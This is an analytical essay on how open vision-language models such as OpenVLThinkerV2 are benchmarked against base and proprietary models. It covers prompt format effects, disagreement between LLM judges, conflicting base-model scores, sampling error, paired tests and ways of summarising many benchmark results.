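Developers of open models train them to give answers in a particular form. The Qwen Team used task-specific format prompts during reinforcement learning and, in a later stage, rewarded the model for following a required format. Hu and colleagues' reward for answer length is 1 within a target range set for each type of task and falls linearly to 0 at a minimum and a maximum length. They say the short target for reading text improves accuracy by cutting unnecessary reasoning that might include invented details.

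A model trained this way gains from strict matching even if it reads images no better than other models. Suppose two models each read 90 of 100 chart values correctly. If the first always writes a bare number and the second adds a unit to 20 of its correct answers, a strict program could score them 90 and 70 because of the format alone.

Whether matching the expected answer format counts as ability depends on what the prompt asked for. A company that feeds answers into a spreadsheet needs "42" every time, and a model that writes "about 42 percent" when asked for a bare number has failed at a useful task. If the prompt doesn't mention units, a model can only know to leave them out from having seen the benchmark's reference answers, and that knowledge is of little use outside the benchmark.

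Rewording the prompt helps to show whether a model can answer briefly on request or depends on a familiar cue. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.2 on TextVQA when the prompt asked for "only the final short answer", but 25.8 when it asked for "a brief, exact answer". On DocVQA, it scored 88.8 and 39.1 with the same two prompts. Ye and colleagues attribute the low scores to long answers. A model with a general ability to answer briefly would have done so with either prompt, so much of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's good format seems to depend on a familiar cue. However, two of the seven rewordings caused most of its large drops, and Ye and colleagues treat the model as an outlier.

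When the prompt clearly asks for a short answer, models seem to gain little from being familiar with the format. The audit's corrections differ between open and proprietary models by only about half a point on average, and by 1.1 points on DocVQA. OpenVLThinkerV2 leads GPT-5 by 5.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.1 on DocVQA, so a 1.1-point difference wouldn't erase its lead. But those two proprietary scores come from the Qwen Team's runs, as does the 59.7 on ChartQA, and the proprietary models could have lost more points to an unfamiliar format in those runs.

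### When judges disagree

An LLM judge avoids most of these problems with wording, but two judges don't always give the same mark. How often they agree depends on the answers they see. Jiang and colleagues had three judges mark 25,560 answers to ChartMuseum, a benchmark of questions about real-world charts, and each pair agreed on about 98%. Ye and colleagues repeated their audit with a second judge, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which agreed with DeepSeek-Chat on only 89.5% of answers. Their judges saw only answers that had already failed, which include many borderline cases. Even so, the two judges accepted similar shares, 31.5% and 33.7%.

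Chen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering*, tested whether the choice of judge changes a comparison between models. They had GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-Max mark the same answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DeepSeek-VL-7B and GPT-4o itself. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the team converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. The two judges' averages were mostly within three points of each other, but they differed by 8.7 points for DeepSeek-VL-7B on a set of everyday questions, the largest gap.

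GPT-4o was marking its own answers, and Qwen-Max was marking those of a smaller model from the same company. Neither judge clearly favored its own company's model. Across the six test sets, when the models answered without web search, GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-VL-7B by an average of 8.9 points with GPT-4o as judge and 8.7 with Qwen-Max. The two judges' results differed more on individual tests. GPT-4o's lead on English questions that need up-to-date knowledge was 21 points with GPT-4o as judge and 18 with Qwen-Max, and its lead on a private Alibaba test set was 5 and 7 points, respectively.

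A lead of two or three points on an LLM-marked benchmark could therefore depend on which judge the developer used. OpenVLThinkerV2's lead over GPT-4o on MathVista is far larger. Its 5.9-point lead on CharXiv is probably also too large to depend on the choice of judge, provided the same judge marked both models. However, Hu and colleagues appear to have taken GPT-4o's CharXiv score from another team's run.

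The test by Chen and colleagues is reassuring about self-marking, but it covers only one pair of judges and older models. Using one of the compared models as the judge remains a risk because it may favour answers in its own style. The risk is smaller when the model only tidies up answers before a program marks them. *ChartAgent* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about charts using visual tools, uses GPT-4o to remove units and symbols from the model's answer and the reference and convert both to the same scale. An arithmetic check then marks the numerical answers. GPT-4o is also one of the models compared, so any mistakes it makes in tidying up could help or hurt its own score.

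Open-model developers can have the opposite conflict of interest. During Qwen3-VL's reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team used two of its own models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3, as judges to reward answers that matched the references. If another Qwen model later marked Qwen3-VL's benchmark answers, Qwen3-VL would already have been trained to satisfy closely related judges. Ye and colleagues avoided both conflicts by choosing judges from DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which had a model among the six they tested.

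## Gains over the base model and whether they can be reproduced

Papers on further-trained 7B-class models usually claim that the new training improved the base model and that the result beats a proprietary model. The second claim is more prominent, but the first describes what the researchers contributed, because most of the model's ability came from a base that another team built. The gain is *T* − *B*, where *T* is the trained model's score and *B* is the base model's. If an unsuitable prompt lowers *B* but not *T*, the lost points are counted as gains from training.

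OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 71.6 on MMMU. Hu and colleagues ran its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, themselves and report a score of 60.2, which makes the gain 11.4 points. The Qwen Team reports 69.6 for the base model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, which would reduce the gain to 2.0 points.

Hu and colleagues open their paper with a chart of relative improvements. A low base score inflates these figures both by increasing the difference and by reducing the number it is divided by. The MMMU gain is 19% with their base score and 3% with the Qwen Team's.

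### Two scores for one base model

The table below repeats this calculation for all 18 benchmarks, with the three RefCOCO grounding tests averaged into one row and OCRBench converted to a 100-point scale. The last column is for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the same model.

| Benchmark | OpenVLThinkerV2 | Base, run by Hu and colleagues | Base, run by the Qwen Team | Gain over first base score | Gain over second base score | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
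|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 71.6 | 60.2 | 69.6 | +11.4 | +2.0 | 74.1 |
| MMBench | 88.2 | 85.1 | 84.5 | +3.1 | +3.7 | 85.3 |
| MMStar | 73.8 | 68.5 | 70.9 | +5.3 | +2.9 | 75.3 |
| MathVista | 79.5 | 74.2 | 77.2 | +5.3 | +2.3 | 81.4 |
| MathVerse | 65.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 | +7.7 | +3.7 | 77.7 |
| MathVision | 53.4 | 45.4 | 53.9 | +8.0 | −0.5 | 62.7 |
| AI2D | 87.5 | 82.3 | 85.7 | +5.2 | +1.8 | 84.9 |
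| ChartQA | 87.4 | 82.8 | 89.6 | +4.6 | −2.2 | 88.6 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 53.0 | 44.5 | 46.4 | +8.5 | +6.6 | 53.0 |
| DocVQA | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.1 | +1.4 | +0.6 | 95.3 |
| OCRBench | 91.1 | 81.9 | 89.6 | +9.2 | +1.5 | 81.9 |
| InfoVQA | 86.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | +3.3 | +3.3 | 86.0 |
| EmbSpatial | 83.1 | 78.2 | 78.5 | +4.9 | +4.6 | 81.1 |
| RefSpatial | 44.6 | 43.9 | 54.2 | +0.7 | −9.6 | 44.6 |
| RoboSpatial | 63.2 | 60.6 | 66.9 | +2.6 | −3.7 | 62.0 |
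| RefCOCO (average) | 90.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 | +3.6 | +1.6 | 88.2 |
| Average gain | | | | +5.3 | +1.2 | |

With the first set of base scores, OpenVLThinkerV2 scores higher than the base model in every row. With the second set, it scores higher in twelve rows and lower in four, and the average gain falls from 5.3 points to 1.2. The gains on CharXiv, EmbSpatial, MMBench and InfoVQA are fairly large with both sets.

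### Which base score to believe

The smaller gains come from subtracting one team's score from another's, a general weakness of comparisons that use borrowed figures. The two teams may not even have used the same questions. The Qwen Team specifies the "mini" versions of MathVista and MathVerse and the English version of MMBench, while Hu and colleagues give only the benchmarks' names.

Rerunning the base model in the same harness is right in principle, and Hu and colleagues say they did so "under the same setting". But the same setting can suit one model much better than the other. In training, they rewarded OpenVLThinkerV2 for putting its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. If Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the non-reasoning version, received the same instructions, it had to work in an unfamiliar format.

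The spatial scores suggest that Hu and colleagues ran the base model with a reasoning prompt. On RefSpatial, the Qwen Team reports 54.2 for the instruct version and 44.6 for the thinking version, so reasoning first seems to lower the score by about ten points. The base model scored 43.9 in the run by Hu and colleagues, close to the thinking version. On RoboSpatial it scored 60.6, also closer to the thinking version's 62.0 than to the instruct version's 66.9. A reasoning prompt explains the MMMU score less well, because the base model's 60.2 is well below the scores of both versions.

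The base model also scored 90.7 on ChartQA in an outside test by Jiang and colleagues. That is much closer to the Qwen Team's 89.6 than to the 82.8 from Hu and colleagues, although the marking in Jiang and colleagues' test was more lenient.

Hu and colleagues probably copied the base model's document scores from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, two of them for the wrong version of the model. The base model's 95.3 on DocVQA and 819 out of 1,000 on OCRBench match the report's scores for the thinking version, and its 83.1 on InfoVQA matches the score for the instruct version. A fresh run is unlikely to match three published scores to the last digit. If the scores were copied this way, the correct OCRBench gain is 15 points out of 1,000 instead of 92.

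### What the control runs show

Hu and colleagues also trained the same base model with two existing methods, standard GRPO and GDPO (a variant for combining several kinds of reward), using the same training data and computing resources each time. This is the best-designed comparison in the paper, because a mistake in the base model's score can't affect it.

OpenVLThinkerV2 beats both control models on all 18 benchmarks. Its lead over the GRPO model averages 2.0 points across the rows of the table above, ranging from 0.8 points on MathVision and DocVQA to 5.0 on ChartQA. Standard GRPO therefore accounts for about 3.3 points of the 5.3-point average gain, and the paper's own methods add the other 2 points.

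Hu and colleagues also tested G²RPO without their controls on answer length and randomness. In their category averages, it scores higher than the GRPO model in five of six categories and slightly lower in mathematics, 64.8 to 65.1. Its average lead is 0.8 points, and adding both controls brings another 1.1. They write that G²RPO gives "the most substantial initial performance improvement", but they measure that improvement from the untrained base, so it includes what standard GRPO would have achieved. On general visual questions, for example, G²RPO gains 5.6 points over the base and GRPO gains 4.5.

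The paper reports no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same method can differ by chance. During training, the GRPO model's accuracy reward on held-out questions fluctuated between 0.685 and 0.695. A lead of less than a point might therefore depend on when training stopped, though that is a less likely explanation for a lead on all 18 benchmarks.

The control runs are also a reason to distrust the smaller gains in the table. The GRPO model scores almost a point lower on average than the Qwen Team reported for the untrained base, including 10.9 points lower on RefSpatial and 7.2 lower on ChartQA. Three days of standard training may have damaged the model, but it seems more likely that the harness used by Hu and colleagues gives every model lower scores on some tests. If so, subtracting the Qwen Team's scores understates OpenVLThinkerV2's gain. The true average gain is probably between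 1.2 and 5.3 points.

### The missing thinking version

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking doesn't appear in the tables of Hu and colleagues, although Alibaba released it in October 2025, six months before their paper.

Alibaba's version scores higher than OpenVLThinkerV2 on six rows of the table, lower on eight, and the same on two. The six include all three mathematics benchmarks, where it leads by 1.9 points on MathVista, 9.3 on MathVision and 11.9 on MathVerse. Someone who wants an 8B model for mathematics would therefore do better with Alibaba's version. OpenVLThinkerV2 leads mostly on reading and locating things, and its largest lead is 9.2 points on OCRBench. The two models' averages over all rows are within half a point of each other.

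There is a case for using OpenVLThinkerV2 as an all-round model. It scores higher than both Alibaba versions on seven rows, including all three document tests, and lower than both on only MathVision and ChartQA. Without it, a user would have to switch between Alibaba's two versions depending on the task. It may also be cheaper to run, since Hu and colleagues capped its answers at 4,096 tokens in training, whereas the Qwen Team allows its models up to 32,768 in text-only tests. Neither team reports answer lengths on the image benchmarks.

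### VideoKR's check of base-model scores

*VideoKR* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found the same problem in papers on video, which reported widely different scores for the same base models. Based on follow-up experiments, it concluded that the main cause was a mismatch between prompts and models. Some papers had given Qwen2.5-VL, which is not a reasoning model, elaborate instructions written for models trained to reason.

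One such prompt, written for the open models Video-R1 and VideoRFT, instructs the model to think "as if you were a human pondering deeply" and encourages expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm". The prompt that Fu and colleagues use for Qwen's instruct models on general video questions requests only the letter of the correct option.

To remedy this, they run every model in the lmms-eval harness and average three runs. Each model gets the prompt its developers published, or the harness's default if there is none, and the number of video frames its developers recommend. The temperature is 0.1, and answers can be up to 8,192 tokens long, which leaves room for reasoning.

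The table shows how much several trained models improve on their base under these rules. The general score averages three benchmarks, and the knowledge score averages four that require expert knowledge, for example to interpret a chemistry experiment.

| Base model and video frames | Further-trained model | Gain, general video | Gain, knowledge-intensive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 frames | Video-R1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
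| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 frames | VideoRFT | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 frames | VideoKR | +1.0 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 128 frames | VideoAuto-R1 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 128 frames | VideoKR | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 128 frames | OneThinker | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 128 frames | VideoAuto-R1 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 128 frames | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.7 | +1.5 |
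| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 128 frames | VideoKR | −0.5 | +3.0 |

The Video-R1, VideoRFT, VideoAuto-R1 and OneThinker rows show an average gain of about zero on general video and 1.4 points on knowledge-intensive video. Without any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 5.0 points on general video and 3.1 on knowledge-intensive video when it is given 128 frames instead of 16. A paper that gave its own model more frames than the base model could therefore report a large gain from the frames alone.

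OneThinker is the model in this table most similar to OpenVLThinkerV2, with the same base model and overlapping training data. Hu and colleagues report its MMMU score as 70.6, which is 10.4 points above their score for the base. Under the evaluation rules of Fu and colleagues, which give the base model a suitable prompt, OneThinker scores 0.4 points below the base on general video and 0.7 above it on knowledge-intensive video. MMMU tests still images, so these results don't disprove the MMMU gain, but they do show that a model with a large reported gain on one kind of test can have almost none on another when the base model is prompted suitably.

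To test the training data by itself, Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with standard GRPO on 50,000 questions from OneThinker's collection. The model lost 3.8 points on general video and gained 0.4 on knowledge-intensive video. That test used an older base model and left out tasks such as grounding, so it provides little evidence of how the data affects image benchmarks.

The VideoKR rows need some caution because Fu and colleagues both trained the model and built VideoKR-Eval, one of the four knowledge benchmarks. Without that benchmark, VideoKR's knowledge gain over Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct falls from 3.0 points to 1.9. Their prompts may also favor VideoKR. On VideoKR-Eval and SciVideoBench, a test with scientific videos, the base model must choose an option without reasoning, while VideoKR reasons first. On MMVU, another test of expert knowledge, both models reason and VideoKR still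 gains 5.2 points, so at least that part of its improvement doesn't come from the prompts.

Even the better result leaves a large gap to proprietary models. VideoKR's 8B model averages 51.5 on the four knowledge benchmarks, about 20 points below GPT-5.4.

### Outside tests of earlier 7B reasoning models

In 2025, several teams used reinforcement learning to turn the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, into a reasoning model. According to *Vision-G1* (2025), which presents one of these models, the others include MM-Eureka, Vision-R1, VL-Rethinker, ThinkLite-VL and the first OpenVLThinker. The teams' methods differ. The VL-Rethinker team, for example, forces the model to reconsider its answers, while the OpenVLThinker team trains each version on reasoning written by the previous one.

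MM-Eureka, VL-Rethinker, OpenVLThinker and Vision-G1 are all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has two published MMMU scores, 58.6 and 51.2. Hu and colleagues list MMMU scores of 57.3 for MM-Eureka, 56.7 for VL-Rethinker, 55.8 for OpenVLThinker and 53.4 for Vision-G1. All four fall between the two base scores, so whether the models improved depends on which base score is used. Their table omits Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so readers can't see this problem from the table.

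Comparison with these models also overstates the effect of OpenVLThinkerV2's training, because they started from an older base. OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 53.4 on MathVision and VL-Rethinker scores 32.3, a gap of 21.1 points. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the base model for OpenVLThinkerV2, scores 45.4 without that training even in the run by Hu and colleagues, so the newer base accounts for at least 13 points of the gap.

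*Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) studies whether vision-language models learn from worked examples in the prompt, and it directly compares VL-Rethinker-7B with its base model. The figures below are for prompts with the fewest examples.

| Type of questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-Rethinker-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, first dataset | 85.4 | 76.5 | −8.9 |
| General, second dataset | 58.7 | 32.4 | −26.3 |
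| Reasoning, first dataset | 88.6 | 85.7 | −2.9 |
| Reasoning, second dataset | 89.0 | 89.6 | +0.7 |
| Reasoning, third dataset | 63.0 | 67.9 | +4.9 |

VL-Rethinker does better on two of the three reasoning datasets and worse on both general ones. The 72-billion-parameter version follows the same pattern on the reasoning datasets, losing 2.6 points on the first and gaining 3.2 and 4.6 on the others, so the differences there are probably real. The 26-point loss is harder to interpret. Such a large drop in visual ability seems unlikely, and a model trained to write long answers can lose points for their form, as some models did on DocVQA.

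Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, offer another explanation for losses on general questions. They stopped three open reasoning models, Vision-R1, R1-Onevision and VLAA-Thinker, at different points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. This shows what the reasoning contributes, because the model stays the same. Accuracy rose at first on all four benchmarks and then leveled off or fell. On MMStar and on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model is misled about what an image shows, it ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled almost all the benefit of reasoning.

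Tian and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort Vision-R1's mistakes. About 55% were errors in reading the image and 33% were errors in logic. In most of the cases where it misread the image, Vision-R1 would have answered correctly if stopped at some earlier point. They call this a loose measure, since a model that gets several attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

They attribute this to the model attending less and less to the image as its own text grows longer. When they reinserted the image at four points during the reasoning, accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. They have their own training method to promote, for which they report gains of 2 to 4%, but the reinsertion test doesn't depend on that method.

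Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning helps with multi-step problems but does little for plain perception, or even harms it. The video results of Fu and colleagues fit this pattern, since the gains were mostly on knowledge-intensive questions. OpenVLThinkerV2 would be an exception if its gains on document reading hold up, and Hu and colleagues designed their limit on answer length to avoid harming perception.

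Independent tests have limits too, and testers often have less computing power than the developers whose claims they check. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) evaluates 22 models, including VL-Rethinker, MM-Eureka and Qwen2.5-VL, and uses each model's original prompt where one exists. But it runs each model only once, because of the number of experiments and limited computing power.

### Audits and reporting standards

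Repeating an evaluation with the same setup doesn't always give the same result. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran three text-only models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM evaluation harness and compared the models' scores with HELM's published ones question by question.

They found several kinds of mismatch. On one benchmark, the two runs used different questions because the data-processing software changed the order of the rows. On another, the published answers of Pythia, an open language model, were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers that earned a few marks. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and random word choice probably explains the mismatches. An average score would have hidden these causes. They also cite an older case in which the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored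 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU depending on the harness, a larger difference than any base-model gap in the running example.

Batzner and colleagues have built a public database to make such differences visible. Each entry records who ran the test, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it and which settings they used. When two teams report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both. The base model's two MMMU scores, 60.2 and 69.6, could appear side by side with their settings.

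The settings are often missing, though. By May 2026, the database had collected more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. On average across the formats, 23% of entries give the temperature, and the same share give the maximum answer length. The schema also covers text models better than models that take images.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard summary for developers to publish with a model. It lists the benchmark, scoring method and prompting method for each score, and separates results obtained without worked examples from the rest. They designed the format after reviewing 68 papers on problems in evaluation reporting, then tried to fill it in for three existing models.

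Dhar and colleagues often had to look through other papers and benchmark websites to find out how answers were marked for OLMo-2 7B, a language model from Ai2 with unusually thorough documentation. They also found that its prompting varied a great deal between benchmarks. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they could find neither the marking method nor the prompting method for any of the published scores, including its 70.7 on MMMU. They haven't yet tested whether developers or readers find the format useful.

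A card of this kind for OpenVLThinkerV2 would need entries for its base model too, since the gain depends on both scores. For MMMU, Hu and colleagues report the base model's score and say they used Qwen's default generation settings, but their paper doesn't include the prompt or say which split they used. Those two details would probably explain why their score for the base model is 9.4 points below the Qwen Team's.

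## Sampling error and the summary of many benchmarks

OpenVLThinkerV2's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o on MMMU is about eight questions out of 900. On a different set of 900 college-exam questions, both scores would have been slightly different, and the lead might have doubled or disappeared. This variation due to the choice of questions is called sampling error. Readers can estimate it from a published score and the number of questions, but they can't estimate the effects of prompts, settings or marking this way.

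### The error of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical distance between the score and what the model would get on the whole pool. OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 71.6% on 900 MMMU questions, so its standard error is √(0.716 × 0.284/900), or 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 71.6 ± 2.9.

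Sampling error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model got more of these 900 questions right. It matters for the claim that a model is "better at college-level questions", because that claim is about the whole pool of such questions. The formula also treats the questions as a random sample from that pool, which most benchmarks are not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling to pick questions. The formula therefore captures only part of the uncertainty.

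### The error of a lead

If two models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. On MMMU this is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval for the lead is 0.9 ± 4.2 points, or from 3.3 points behind to 5.1 ahead.

When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can give a more precise estimate of the lead. Only questions that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. If *d* is the share of the *n* questions that fit this description, the standard error of the lead is about √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 0.25, the MMMU interval narrows to 0.9 ± 3.3, which still includes zero.

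Nobody has published the data needed to calculate *d* for this pair, so 0.25 is a guess. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two ways of choosing frames from a long video, and the two runs split, with one right and one wrong, on 37 of 200 questions (18.5%). Two models from different companies probably differ more often than that. If their errors were unrelated, *d* would be 0.41 on MMMU and pairing would not reduce the sampling error.

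With *d* = 0.25, exactly one model is right on about 224 of the 900 MMMU questions, and a lead of eight means they split 116 to 108. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and 224 tosses give a split at least that uneven more than 60% of the time. This paired comparison is called McNemar's test. A lead of eight would be convincing if exactly one model were right on only about a dozen questions.

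In a real case of the same size, Lin's audit used a paired comparison to test frame-selection methods on 900 questions. The best method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.9 points, twice the MMMU lead, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to +5.0, which included zero.

A confidence interval for the difference between two models can include zero without showing that the models are equal. Lin uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen size. The data showed that the frame-choosing methods were within five points of the simple one, but could not show that they were within three. The MMMU comparison gives the same result at *d* = 0.25. The numbers therefore support the claim "within five points of GPT-4o on MMMU", provided the two runs were comparable.

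On MathVista, by contrast, sampling error cannot explain OpenVLThinkerV2's 15.7-point lead. Even without pairing, the interval is 11.8 to 19.6 points, and the lead is almost eight standard errors. Against the higher score that Yu and colleagues report for GPT-4o-latest, the lead is 7.9 points, which is still four standard errors. Any remaining doubt concerns the settings, marking or training data.

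The next table applies the unpaired formula to all nine benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues list a GPT-4o score. The question counts are approximate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Lead over GPT-4o | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 900 | 0.9 | ±4.2 |
| MMBench | 3,000 | 3.9 | ±1.7 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 8.7 | ±3.3 |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 15.7 | ±3.9 |
| MathVerse | 2,500 | 24.6 | ±2.7 |
| MathVision | 3,000 | 23.0 | ±2.4 |
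| AI2D | 3,100 | 2.6 | ±1.7 |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 0.7 | ±1.9 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 1,000 | 5.9 | ±4.4 |

Seven of the nine leads are larger than their margins, the exceptions being MMMU and ChartQA. A paired comparison would probably not bring the ChartQA margin below the lead. Even if one model were right and the other wrong on only 12% of the questions, the margin would be ±1.4.

In the CharXiv row, the intervals for OpenVLThinkerV2 (49.9 to 56.1) and GPT-4o (44.0 to 50.2) overlap slightly, yet OpenVLThinkerV2's lead is larger than the margin of error on that lead. It is a common mistake to read such an overlap as a sign that the difference is not significant. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models combine facts, warns that overlap between two models' intervals is not a significance test and that models tested on the same questions need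 a paired analysis.

Some margins in the table are too small because questions come in groups. For example, a model that can't do a MathVerse problem will tend to fail every version of it. Miller recommends calculating the error from groups instead of single questions, and found that this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *RAMP* (2026), a study of how to read answers out of vision-language models, keeps all questions about one image together for the same reason. If models always got all five versions of a MathVerse problem right or all five wrong, the margin would grow from ±2.7 to ±6.0, still far below the 24.6-point lead. But on Lin's benchmark, which has three questions per video, the correction changed the standard error by at most 2%.

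### Why a borrowed score rules out the better test

A paired test needs each model's score on each question. Scores taken from other sources are only totals, so Hu and colleagues could run paired tests only against models whose answers they had, such as their control models.

In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) also had to use an unpaired test, because the MMLU scores for its nine language models came from a published table that gave only totals. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o on 14,042 questions. Chandrahas notes that a paired test could only have reduced the number of non-significant gaps, since some questions are hard for every model. Developers who borrow published totals therefore usually make their own real leads harder to prove.

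### How many questions a one-point lead takes

To plan a test, an evaluator chooses the smallest lead *δ* worth detecting. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of *δ*. The number of questions needed is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d*/*δ*². For a one-point lead at *d* = 0.25, this is 7.84 × 0.25/0.0001, or about 19,600 questions. The ten most common benchmarks together have about 21,600.

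The formula can also be solved for the smallest lead a benchmark can reliably detect. At *d* = 0.25, this is 4.7 points for MMMU, 4.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions and 2.6 points for one of 3,000. Reliably detecting OpenVLThinkerV2's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5 on EmbSpatial would take about half a million questions.

Smaller samples are common in research on training methods, and Lin shows how misleading they can be. One method gained 6.5 points on the first 200 of the 900 video questions but 1.7 on the full set. Another scored 3.0 points below a simple alternative on the subset but 0.6 above it on the full set. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results. In the main comparison, the wrong method came out ahead in 35.8% of the subsets.

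Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because lucky guesses count. Suppose a model knows 62% of the answers on a 900-question test and guesses the rest among four options. It will score about 71.6%, but luck alone will typically move the result by eight questions either way, which is the size of the MMMU lead.

### What repeated runs add

Many papers run a model three times and report the spread of its scores, which is easy to mistake for the margin of error on a comparison between models. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video and images from cameras, ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It explains that this shows the scores are reproducible but is no basis for saying that one model is better than another. All three runs use the same questions, so the spread leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions,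 which is the largest source.

Scores vary more between runs for some models than for others. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of engineering drawings, reports standard deviations between 0.31 and 3.03 points for eleven models over three runs. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, ran five proprietary models five times each on 210 questions. The standard deviations ranged from 1.7 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.0, but the models' ranking did not change. A single run of a proprietary model on a small test can therefore be off by several points, in addition to any error from the choice of questions.

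Miller separates the two sources of error by writing the variance of a score on *n* questions as (Var(*x*) + E[σ²])/*n*, where *x* is the model's chance of getting a question right and σ² is the variance of its score on that question. Averaging *K* runs divides only the second term by *K*. In Miller's example, where a model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against setting the temperature to 0 merely to make results steadier, because this turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and the score then depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

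Scores also vary between training runs of the same model. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model three times and found standard deviations of 0.47 points on MMMU, 0.52 on MathVista and 0.31 on MMBench. If OpenVLThinkerV2 varied by the same amount, two training runs would typically differ by about 0.7 points on MMMU. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) found that single runs on text and image classification often showed gains of 0.5 to 2.3 points, which a paired test over three seeds did not confirm. That test is deliberately strict, so some of the gains may be real.

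### Counting wins

The simplest way to summarize dozens of benchmark scores is to count wins. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* does this, reporting that Xiaomi's model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 35 of 40 tasks. If the two models were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of 35 or more wins would be less than one in a million.

The tasks are not independent, though, because they include MMBench in English and Chinese, two versions of MMMU-Pro and three versions of ScreenSpot, a test of finding items on a computer screen. At least four are text-only tests, such as GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, and these don't measure vision. Even so, MiMo-VL-7B is very probably the better model on most of these tests.

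A count of wins also doesn't reflect their size. MiMo-VL-7B's 0.2-point win on DocVQA (95.7 to 95.5) counts the same as its 42.0-point win on VLMs are Blind (79.4 to 37.4), a test of simple geometric perception. The five losses include one of 4.1 points on Video-MMMU and one of 3.1 on OCRBench, so a user who mainly wants to read text in images should probably prefer the older model despite the 35 wins.

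### Averages and the categories they hide

An average across benchmarks reflects the size of each lead, but small benchmarks contribute a disproportionate share of its sampling error. When the benchmarks have equal weight, each one's contribution to the variance of the average is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is its number of questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, averaged two text benchmarks for a family of language models. GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the variance, and MMLU, with 14,042, contributed 9%.

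The general category in the OpenVLThinkerV2 paper (MMMU, MMBench and MMStar) shows a similar pattern. The model's average is 4.5 ± 1.9 points above GPT-4o's, a larger gap than chance would explain. MMMU has a sixth of the questions but contributes more than half of the variance, while almost all of the lead comes from MMBench and MMStar.

A model can also have the higher average but score lower in whole categories. The table below uses Hu and colleagues' scores on the 15 benchmarks for which they list Gemini 2.5 Pro, three in each category.

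| Category | OpenVLThinkerV2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics | 66.2 | 79.6 |
| Charts and diagrams | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Documents | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| Spatial reasoning | 63.6 | 54.4 |
| All five categories | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| All except mathematics | 77.2 | 76.3 |

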